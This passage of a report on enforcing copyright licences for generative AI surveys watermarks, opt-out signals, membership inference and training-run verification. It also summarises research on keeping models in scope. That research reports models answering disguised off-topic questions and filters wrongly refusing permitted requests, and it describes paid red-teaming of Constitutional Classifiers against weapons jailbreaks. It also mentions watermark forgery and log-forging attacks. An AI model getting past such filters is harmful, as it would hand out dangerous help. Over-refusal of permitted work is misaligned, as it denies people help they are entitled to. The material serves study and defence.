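These are very good results for SynthID-O, though its own developers ran the test. As with content filters, even a low false-positive rate can still produce many errors. At 0.1%, a social network that checks 10 million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

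Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. Under the harshest edits, the decoder got 98.1% of the payload's digits right on average. If errors were independent and uncorrected, it would read a 32-digit account number perfectly only about 54% of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, and extra digits can help correct them. Still, a studio needs stronger evidence to identify the user who made a Batman clip than to identify the service that generated it.

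### Deliberate removal and forgery

Those figures are for everyday edits. An attacker can try to remove a watermark or add it to a picture the service never made. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and describe training against worst-case attacks as largely unsolved. They aimed to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive, and judged it enough to defend against attackers who have limited computing power and can't see the system's inner workings.

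A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of where a picture came from. The picture may come from a camera, from a service that uses another watermark, or from an open model, which a person can run at home without the step that adds the mark. Someone may also have removed the mark. A mark that is present is better evidence, but someone could forge it to make the hypothetical service appear responsible for a Batman clip from somewhere else. The service could defend itself by keeping a log of everything it generated, though a studio would have to trust the log.

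Public detectors let rights holders check files without asking the developer, but they also let attackers practise against them. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many requests a detector accepts per second. In October 2025, Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text as artificial in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Infringements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

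The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, sets out how companies can comply with the Act. One part covers marking by the companies that provide AI systems. The other covers the visible labels that the Act requires those who use the systems to put on deepfakes and on some texts about matters of public interest. The code is voluntary and adds no new duties, but signing it may make compliance easier to demonstrate.

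California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The original version required a hidden mark, the option of a visible one, and a free public detection tool, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, as the National Law Review notes. At first it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment that took effect on September 30 removed that threshold and rewrote the rules on detection and provenance, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

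From January 1, 2027, the Californian scheme will also require large online platforms, including social networks and search engines, to check for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* summary. This could make the records more useful, because a studio gains little from a signed clip if no website checks the signature.

These marking duties apply whether or not the content is licensed. The hypothetical service would break the rules by releasing an unmarked clip of Stitch, even though it is licensed to draw him, while its unlicensed Batman clip would comply if properly marked.

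### Signals from rights holders to developers

Rights holders can also use machine-readable signals to tell developers what they may do with a work. The oldest of these signals is robots.txt, a text file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages of a website. A site can list Google-Extended in this file to refuse certain AI uses by Google while staying in Google's search results. Rights holders can also plant hidden marks in their works to detect later whether a developer trained on them.

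Robots.txt was designed to control visits to pages, so it is a clumsy way to express permission for particular uses. A publisher may want search engines to index an article but not want AI companies to train on it. Several newer signals try to express this directly:

| Signal | Where it sits | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol | Website or page | Whether the owner reserves the right to text and data mining |
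| IETF AI preferences | Website or page | Which kinds of AI use the owner accepts |
| Really Simple Licensing | Website | Licence terms, including payment |
| Statement in a C2PA record | The file itself | Whether the creator allows AI training |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use and on ways to attach those preferences to web content. A group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing the same year. *Generative AI and intellectual property* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on copyright and generative AI, found no single proven and broadly accepted solution.

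None of these signals blocks a crawler, the software that collects web pages. Whether a developer must obey them depends on the law and on any contract it has signed. In the EU, a 2019 directive lets developers copy publicly available works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right "in an appropriate manner", which includes machine-readable means. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy to identify and respect such reservations. A signal can therefore have legal force in the EU even if its technical standard is voluntary. But Arnaudo and colleagues report continuing disputes over which signals count as machine-readable and whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining.

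American law has no equivalent opt-out rule. A company that accepts the payment terms in a Really Simple Licensing file is bound by them, as it would be by any other licence, but one that ignores the file has not agreed to them. A court would then have to decide on other grounds whether its copying was lawful.

A developer that obeys every signal can still train on a work whose owner has opted out, because the signals are attached to particular websites and files, while copyright covers the work wherever it appears. For example, Universal Music Group puts a "noai" tag in the code of a page on its website, but the tag doesn't cover a Universal song that a fan has uploaded elsewhere. A statement in a file's provenance record can stay with the file when it is copied, but it is lost if somebody removes the record.

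### Keeping outputs inside the service

A company can also accept that its model will sometimes produce output it shouldn't, and control where that output goes. The music generator Udio took this approach when it settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal. Universal Music Group (2025) announced on October 30 that the two companies would launch a subscription service in 2026, with models trained on authorised and licensed music. Until then, Udio would keep its existing product running but hold users' creations inside a "walled garden" and add fingerprinting and filtering. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said the new platform would not allow downloads, according to Newsday.

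An audio fingerprint is a compact description of a recording, based on features such as which frequencies are strongest at each moment. Unlike a watermark, it adds nothing to the sound. Software compares the fingerprint with a database and can recognise a recording even after compression or added noise. A service can fingerprint its outputs to find copies of songs it has not licensed, or register the fingerprints so that other websites can recognise a song taken off the platform. The announcement does not specify which of these Udio would do.

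Music fingerprints work best on copies of a particular recording. A newly generated song in the style of a singer who refused permission may match nothing in the database. Image filters that compare outputs with film stills have the same limitation.

Udio later added copy protection to its streams. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that Udio adopted a service that supports Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's copy-protection systems. Such systems encrypt the music and give the key only to approved players, which enforce the streaming platform's rules. This makes ordinary copying much harder, but someone can still record the music from a loudspeaker. A watermark or registered fingerprint would help identify that recording.

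Universal was still developing the new platform with Udio in September 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). That month it also agreed to a similar project with the audio company ElevenLabs. Universal Music Group (2026) describes a platform where fans will make remixes, mashups, new interpretations and "personalized vocal experiences" with music from participating artists. The companies announced it without a name or release date.

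ArtistDirect reports that the platform will draw only on artists who opt in. That could mean the songs that fans can remix, the training data, or both. ElevenLabs will also keep the platform separate from its existing song generator and from the music models it offers to other businesses, so any limits on the new platform would not automatically apply to those products. The companies have not announced whether fans will be able to take their remixes elsewhere, so it is too early to call the platform closed in the way Udio's is.

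### What a platform can enforce

A remix platform can use an allow-list more easily than a general generator can, because users start from a recording in a catalogue. The platform leaves out songs by artists who have not opted in, and if an artist withdraws, it can remove their songs the same day without retraining the model. It also knows which recording each user chose, so it can pay for that use without estimating influence. None of this accounts for what the model learned from other recordings. If users can also type free descriptions or upload sounds, the platform faces the recognition problem again.

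A closed platform can also correct its mistakes later. In the earlier example of an image service that generates 10 million pictures a day, a fairly good filter missed 2,500 forbidden ones daily, or 75,000 in a month. If a studio later supplies better reference pictures of an obscure character, and every generated picture is still on the service's own computers, the service can scan them all again and withdraw those it now recognises. It can also suspend an account, limit who sees a picture or stop its commercial use. It can do little about copies that users have downloaded.

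These powers limit the harm from an unlicensed output, but the model can still produce it. An image of Batman would fall outside the hypothetical licence whether subscribers viewed it on a closed service or downloaded it. Users also give up a good deal, since a musician who cannot download a song cannot release it elsewhere or finish it in a studio.

A closed platform also doesn't settle the claims of owners who have not agreed to it. Sony, the only major label without a Udio deal, sued the company again in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). Keeping songs inside Udio's service may reassure Universal about where they go, but it gives Sony no evidence of which recordings Udio trained on.

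## Checking a developer's claim from outside

Sony can listen to the songs that Udio generates, but it cannot see the model or the recordings it was trained on. Most rights holders are in the same position. What they can check depends on whether they have only a service's outputs or also have the model's parameters or records of the training run.

### Testing a service with random requests

Outputs are enough to test the scope claim. Suppose a studio sends the hypothetical video service 3,000 independent requests, chosen at random from the kinds that users send, and none of the clips falls outside the licence. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

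(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>

At *p* = 0.1%, this is about 5%, so the studio can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean requests is a quick way to get the same answer.

If the service handles 10 million requests a day, a violation rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 violations daily. The studio would need about 30 million clean results to show that there is at most one a day, and somebody would have to judge every clip. This also assumes that the judge recognises every violation. If the judge misses half of them, the 0.1% limit doubles to 0.2%. A studio knows its own characters well but may not recognise an obscure illustrator's, so its test is better evidence about its own property than about the licence as a whole.

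A random sample also contains very few requests from determined users. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from somebody trying hard to get a forbidden clip, and half of these attempts succeed. The service then releases 500 such clips a day, but a sample of 3,000 requests has about an 86% chance of including none of them. These users also try again after a refusal and tell others what worked, so the violation rate can rise after the test even if the service stays the same.

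The studio can hire testers to behave like determined users. This matters because some concept-erasure methods that worked well with ordinary prompts failed badly when researchers searched for weaknesses. But if the testers find nothing, the studio can't calculate a failure rate from that, because the testers' requests are not a random sample of what users will try.

### Guessing what was in the training data

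To test the training claim from outputs, researchers use membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given work was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to spot differences between a model's behaviour on its training data and on other data. A simpler test, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes, uses only the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a work. Training lowers the loss on training works, so the tester guesses that a work *x* was among them if

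*L*(*x*, *θ*) < *τ*

where *τ* is a chosen threshold.

A work can also have a low loss because it is predictable, like a new nursery rhyme that resembles old ones. An owner who wants to convince a court therefore needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would give a positive result for a work the developer had not used. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the company can measure this rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would require training many versions of the model without the work, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training.

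Researchers have tried to estimate the rate in easier ways. For example, a newspaper might compare the model's loss on an old article with its loss on articles published after training ended. But the newer articles mention new people and events, so the model's loss on them may be higher even if it was never trained on the old one.

Comparing a published work with unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". In their example, a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia articles about the books use Harry's name. Membership inference is therefore least reliable for famous works,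 whose owners may have the most reason to sue.

Extraction gives much better evidence. If a short prompt leads a model to recite a long, distinctive passage, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. The second number is enormous for a long passage, so the rate is very low. The near-complete *Harry Potter* memorised by Llama 3.1 70B is evidence of this kind, but models memorise few books so thoroughly.

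### Marks planted before publication

An owner can make the false-positive rate known by planting something random in a work before publishing it:

1. The owner makes a list of *N* meaningless strings, draws one at random and hides it in a web page's code, where crawlers will find it but readers will not.
2. Later, the owner calculates a suspect model's loss on all *N* strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.
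3. The owner concludes that the developer trained on the page if the planted string is among the lowest *k*.

If the model never saw the planted string, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The false-positive rate is therefore at most

*k*/*N*

If a developer's model was not trained on a work, the chance that a string hidden in that work, picked at random from 1,000 candidates, is among the ten the model predicts best is at most 1%, whatever else the training data contained. Meeus and colleagues proposed hidden strings under the name "copyright traps", and Zhang and colleagues added the ranking that guarantees this limit. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere, since a model could then learn it without training on the work itself.

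The ranking needs the model's loss, and many commercial services return only text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, designed a mark that an owner can detect from text alone:

1. The owner draws 250 pairs of fairly common words at random, such as "below" and "prevent".
2. A language model makes small edits to the owner's texts so that the two words of a pair appear in the same text more often, without changing the meaning.
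3. The owner asks the suspect model for 20,000 texts and measures how often the words of each pair occur together.
4. The owner compares the chosen pairs with all the pairs that the draw could have produced.

Suppose 10% of all possible pairs occur together unusually often in the model's texts. If the model never saw the marked texts, about 25 of the 250 chosen pairs should also occur together unusually often. If 45 do, the probability of getting that many by chance is well under one in 1,000. The calculation depends only on the pairs having been drawn at random, so it holds for any model.

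The researchers fine-tuned four models, with two to nine billion parameters, on three marked sets of exam questions. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, they detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs. The better of two earlier methods that also used only outputs detected it in 36. The researchers could still detect the mark when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. They did not test general training, where one owner's catalogue would usually be a far smaller share of the data.

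Results for images are less consistent. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025) tested planted marks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One mark was detectable with over 90% accuracy after two kinds of fine-tuning on paintings, but accuracy fell substantially when the fine-tuning also changed the text encoder. The paper also presents a way to remove such marks.

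If 1,000 owners test the same innocent model, each with a guaranteed false-positive rate of 1%, about ten will wrongly accuse its developer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports that image marks can produce false claims in this way. Some random keys also produce more false positives than others. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested text watermarks on unmarked material at a stated false-positive rate of 1%. On computer code, about 24% of the keys for the well-known KGW scheme had a true rate above 1.5%. Some planted marks use the same scheme, so an owner should test a key on unmarked material before relying on it.

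### Testing a whole catalogue

Owners cannot mark works that are already public, but they can combine weak evidence from many works, a method called dataset inference. Suppose that training on a picture lowers the model's loss on it by only a tenth of the normal variation between pictures. A single picture would reveal almost nothing. But if a photographer compared the model's average loss on 10,000 published pictures with its average loss on 10,000 unpublished ones, the difference would be about seven times what chance would typically produce.

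The published and unpublished pictures must be alike in every other way. A photographer who published the best pictures and kept the rest would be comparing good pictures with bad ones. Choosing at random which to publish removes that difference, but the photographer has to plan this before publishing. Zhang and colleagues would still object that other people copy and imitate published pictures, so a model may learn from the imitations. For that reason, a whole-catalogue test lacks the guarantee that a planted mark provides, although it is much more sensitive than a test of one work.

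A negative result from any of these tests is weak evidence that the developer did not use the works. The developer may have stripped out the mark, or the model may have learned too little from each work for the test to detect. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning, where membership inference may do no better than chance on the deleted records even though the deletion failed.

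### Why parameters cannot prove absence

Someone with the model's parameters can calculate any loss directly, rank planted strings, and look for an erased character in the model's internal activity. This access makes it easier to show that a developer used a work, but it does not solve the problem of showing that the developer did not.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each based on the average gradient of a batch of *b* works:

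*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* − *η* · (1/*b*) Σ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

where *η* sets the size of the step and the sum runs over the works *z* in the batch. Different works can have the same average. In a model with one parameter, two works with gradients of 2 and 4 move it exactly as far as two others with gradients of 1 and 5, because both pairs average 3. Anyone who later examines the parameter cannot tell which pair the developer used.

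Real models have millions or billions of parameters, so an exact match is much harder to find. Thudi and colleagues proved that close matches exist under realistic assumptions, and they found some for standard models and data sets. Training can therefore produce the same parameters with or without a given work. If unlearning meant only reaching parameters that the developer could have obtained without the work, a developer could claim success without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a procedure, and that a developer can prove only that it carried out a particular procedure.

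Parameters can still provide strong positive evidence, since a model can't plausibly recite most of a novel by accident. But after an edit like those used for concept erasure, the studio has to ask what the developer did as well as test the result. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about outputs, because an edited model can pass every output test while the information stays in its earlier layers. The paper shows that exact, checkable deletion is possible if the developer calculates the whole model from fixed formulas, but such a model is far too weak for commercial use. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories, it classified only 49.2% of pictures correctly before further training on its own predictions, and 45.5% afterwards.

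### Checking the training run

A developer can keep a log of the training run, with the batch used at each step and regular copies of the parameters. Thudi and colleagues warned that a dishonest developer could edit the log, replacing each batch that contained a forbidden work with one that didn't but had nearly the same effect. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested such forgeries in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Repeating a step on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so a forgery can go unnoticed if its errors are no larger than that variation. The errors left by existing forgeries were often orders of magnitude larger, so a checker who repeated the steps would notice them. Better forgeries may be possible, although Suliman and colleagues conjecture that a perfect one is computationally infeasible even for simple models. According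 to *zkUnlearner* (2025), choosing batches by public randomness also makes forgery much harder, because the developer can't pick the substitutes.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined several checks into what they call a proof of training data:

1. The developer calculates a random seed from hashes of all the training data. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing even one bit of the data would change the order completely.
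2. The developer gives the checker the data, the code and copies of the parameters saved during training.
3. The checker measures how well each copy *W* has memorised a sample of texts *d*:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − *L*(*d*, *W*)

Memorisation normally peaks just after the model trains on a text, so a false log shows the peak in the wrong place or not at all.

4. The checker retrains from one saved copy to the next wherever something looks suspicious, and compares the results.

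On a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. They detected invented copies of the parameters and large omissions from the data. Secret additions are harder to detect, because the checker can't test for memorisation of a text that nobody has disclosed. Retraining reveals an addition only if the checker retrains the part of the run that used it, and small additions can go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". That is a serious gap for licensing, since a few hundred pictures may be enough for a model to imitate an artist. The checker also sees all of the developer's data and parameters, which few developers would accept.

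*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of that disclosure. A program running alongside the training records fingerprints of the data and parameters at every step, links them in a signed chain and replays a random sample of steps. An outsider can use the resulting certificate to check whether a particular text was in the data. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. It added at most 19% to the training time of the largest model, which they split between graphics processors. That set-up suits the method best, because the program can copy data while the processors communicate.

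The tests replayed 1% of the steps. If a developer adds undeclared works in 300 steps, the replayed sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of those steps. If the developer adds them in only ten, the sample has a 90% chance of missing them all. An image model may process thousands of pictures in one step, so ten steps could include a whole franchise, although one brief exposure might not teach the model much. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computers.

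### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A chip can provide stronger protection against tampering than software alone. In a trusted execution environment, the chip encrypts its memory so that the computer's owner can't read it, and signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. In a process called attestation, an outsider can check that signature against the chip manufacturer's keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chips extend this protection across several graphics processors and the links between them. The PAL*M framework (2026) uses such hardware to certify properties of large generative models' training data.

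The computing overhead depends heavily on the equipment. Many older systems have secure processors but no secure graphics chips, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely inside a secure processor is often impractical. It proposes running the heavy calculations on ordinary graphics chips while the secure processor rechecks a random sample of them. The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer. The developer usually has physical access to the machines, and researchers have broken this kind of protection on current processors with physical attacks.

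A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the data or parameters, a digital seal that prevents anyone from swapping them later. The developer can then prove that every training step followed the stated procedure on the committed data.

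Proving every step is still extremely slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. Their own method is much faster because it proves something narrower:

1. The developer commits to the finished model's parameters *θ*.
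2. The auditor chooses a set of texts *S*, which the developer could not have prepared for.
3. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed parameters really give the score

*v* = *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*S*))

where *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the model and *L* is a measure that the auditor has chosen.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A complete proof would take longer. The method could work well with planted strings, though it does not establish what the developer trained on. An owner could get the model's loss on each string, with a proof that it is correct, and rank the strings by loss without seeing the parameters. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 strings would take about a day and a half.

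| Method | Scale of the test | Reported cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | No large departure from the declared data |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time for the largest model | Whether given data were used, if nobody tampered |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step | Every training step was correct |
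| Liang and colleagues | Up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations | The finished model's score on chosen texts |

Verifying fine-tuning is more realistic than verifying full training, because the developer may need to prove changes only to a small adapter. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer swaps in a work that the agreed policy does not allow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how a developer can fold the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. A studio could use such a certificate to check that a custom model's adapter was trained only on the studio's own pictures, but it would learn nothing about the pictures used to train the base model.

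### Files and rights

Even if all of these costs fell to zero, proving which files a model was trained on would not prove that the files were licensed. Suppose the hypothetical service could prove that it trained on exactly 100 million listed files, and one of them was a drawing of Batman that a fan had uploaded under a Creative Commons licence. The drawing would still be unlicensed, because the fan had no right to license Batman.

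Proofs of training assume that somebody else has already vouched for the data set. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states this assumption and notes that earlier work shares it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that goes a little further by having a developer commit to its data and then answer auditors' questions about them, with a proof for each answer. A studio could use it to ask whether any file closely matches a known picture of Batman, but the check would face the same recognition problem as a filter.

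The service could also require a signed permission for every file. The signature would show who gave permission, but not whether that person owned the rights to everything in the picture. For a song, the checker might need to trace separate rights in the recording, the composition and the singer's identity, some of which may have been transferred several times. Courts and lawyers settle such questions from contracts, because the answers can't be calculated from the file.

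Matching also depends on what counts as the same work. A hash identifies one exact file, so proof that a picture was absent from the training data doesn't cover a cropped copy. Similarly, proof that a song was absent doesn't cover songs that an older model generated after learning from it, which is the issue in the dispute over Suno's data.

### What institutions check now

Outsiders rely mostly on what developers choose or have to disclose, and some disclose nothing. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI companies on how much they publish about their models. Midjourney scored zero on all 20 indicators about data in the center's *Midjourney Transparency Report*. It had not disclosed how it acquires data, whom it licenses it from, how much it uses or whether any outsider has access to it. A painter or film studio therefore has no disclosures about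 data to check, though the score isn't evidence that Midjourney used any particular work.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main data sets and the most heavily used websites, but doesn't require a list of individual works. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their data sets. The summary must include whether the data sets contain copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed the data sets. An illustrator could learn from such a summary that a developer used a particular website, but usually not whether it used a particular drawing.

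These summaries also depend on the developer's honesty. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models asks companies to document how they filter their data. In *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) found that this documentation relies on trust, with technical checks only after somebody reports or detects an infringement. They also describe AB 412, a stricter Californian bill that would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they used but did not become law.

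Certification lets a third party review a developer's claim. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by Ed Newton-Rex, a former vice president of Stability AI, certifies companies that license the protected works they train on. It refuses those that rely on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. When it launched in January 2024, it had certified nine companies working in images, music and voice, according to The Verge's *AI models that don't violate copyright are getting a new certification label*. The label covers only how a model was trained, so a certified model may still draw Batman from a description. The review also relies on what companies submit about their data and licences, without cryptographic proof that the submission is complete.

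A licence can give the owner a right to audit the developer's records. This could be the most useful arrangement for a studio, because the contract can specify which logs the developer must keep, how often an independent auditor may test the service and what happens after a failure. The auditor could work inside the company, which would reduce worries about trade secrets. But only parties to the contract have this right, and the owners most worried about unlicensed use usually have no licence with the developer.

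Those owners can sue and ask the court to order an inspection of the training data, which can reveal far more than any test of outputs. Universal and Sony, for example, say that access to Suno's data in their first case let them identify the recordings listed in their second. But inspection is slow and expensive, confidentiality orders often keep the details from the public, and a painter with no lawyer is unlikely to obtain an inspection.

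*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes that when a court presumes a model derives from an infringing one, the developer should have to show otherwise with a "Provenance Packet". The packet could include the developer's licences, a record of which models it built on and hashed lists of all its training data. Courts would accept membership inference only as supporting evidence, because of its error rates. Hashing would stop a developer from quietly changing the lists later, but an inspector would still have to check whether they were complete when the developer made them.

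## What this shows about other limits on model output

Companies also limit models for reasons unrelated to copyright. A bank may want its customer-service assistant to answer only questions about banking. An AI developer may want to be sure that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. Both rules are scope constraints, and developers enforce them with much the same tools they use to enforce licence limits. But the situations differ, so a result about one constraint may not apply to another.

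| | Licensed content | One subject | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the boundary | The parties to the licence, and courts if they disagree | The company that offers the assistant | Developers, with advice from scientists and governments |
| How sharp it is | Clear for named characters, vague for styles and settings | Mostly clear, and the company can redraw it | Clear for weapon instructions, vague where they shade into ordinary science |
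| What one violation costs | Usually money | Usually a wasted answer or some embarrassment | Possibly many lives |
| Whether users push against it | Many do, some without meaning to | Some do, for free help or for fun | Few do, but some are very determined |

The bank's rule is an allow-list, like the hypothetical video licence. The rule against weapons is a block-list with a few broad entries.

### Keeping a language model to one subject

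The simplest way to restrict an assistant is to write the rule into its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a banking helper and a medical scheduler, and listed what each should and should not answer. They asked each assistant 50 questions on its subject and 3,351 exam questions on other subjects, putting each off-topic question once plainly and once in disguise. The table gives percentages for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

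| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

The two best models kept to their subjects well, so a written allow-list can work for text. But leading models still gave off-topic answers when the researchers disguised the questions more elaborately. Answering one disguised question also made a model more likely to answer others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at first, but under 3% once it had answered one.

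Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each question raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of on-topic questions. With the same reminder, Google's Gemma-3 (27B) answered only 37% of on-topic questions, down from 74%.

A company can also train the restriction into the model, but it can't collect examples of every request that the model should refuse. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) studied how a model handles requests missing from its training examples. They restricted a model with seven billion parameters to six language tasks, such as summarising articles and judging whether a review is positive. Their examples of forbidden requests covered only mathematics and running simple programs. They tested the model on other kinds, such as general questions and recipes.

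Two of their methods use the model's internal activity. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activity *h* stays the same for permitted requests but changes completely for forbidden ones. For the forbidden requests, training reduces

max(0, cos(*h*<sub>old</sub>, *h*<sub>new</sub>))

which reaches zero when the new activity is at right angles to the old, and the model can then no longer write a sensible answer. A probe leaves the model unchanged. It is a small separate network that reads the activity and decides whether the model should answer. The figures are again percentages.

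| Method | Forbidden requests refused, familiar kinds | Forbidden requests refused, new kinds | Permitted requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 70 | 42 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 95 | 28 | 1 |
| Circuit breaking | 100 | 79 | 10 |
| Probe | 100 | 91 | 19 |

Fine-tuning was meant to teach the model an allow-list, but the model in effect learned a block-list. It refused the kinds of request it had seen refused in training and answered most of the others. The probe came closest to an allow-list, but it refused almost a fifth of legitimate requests. Results varied a good deal between tasks. When the permitted tasks were mathematics and programs instead, the probe refused 93% of new kinds of request and only 4% of permitted ones.

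The hypothetical video service would be harder to confine than any of these assistants. Questions about bank transfers resemble other questions about banking, so software can learn to recognise the subject, but the generic material that the licence permits has nothing in common except that nobody owns it. Refusing every doubtful request is also practical for a bank's assistant but not for a video service.

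### Filters against dangerous requests

The strongest case for filters comes from Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains these filters on examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a written description of what the filters should allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

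Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter cheaper and harder to defeat. It now works in stages:

1. While Claude writes, a probe reads its internal activity *ψ* and calculates a score,

*z*<sub>probe</sub> = *W*<sup>T</sup>*ψ* + *b*

where *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has to produce the activity anyway.

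2. If the score is high enough, the system sends the conversation to a separate classifier, a smaller language model. This happens with about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores,

*z* = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

and stops the answer if the result passes a second threshold.

The researchers first tested probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and adding a classifier lowered that rate.

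The researchers also paid people to attack complete systems. Testers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers recorded a serious flaw if a strategy got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious flaws per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
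|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found one serious flaw in the last system in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. No strategy worked for all eight questions. Tests by hired attackers don't measure the failure rate in real use, but few published safeguards have survived so much testing.

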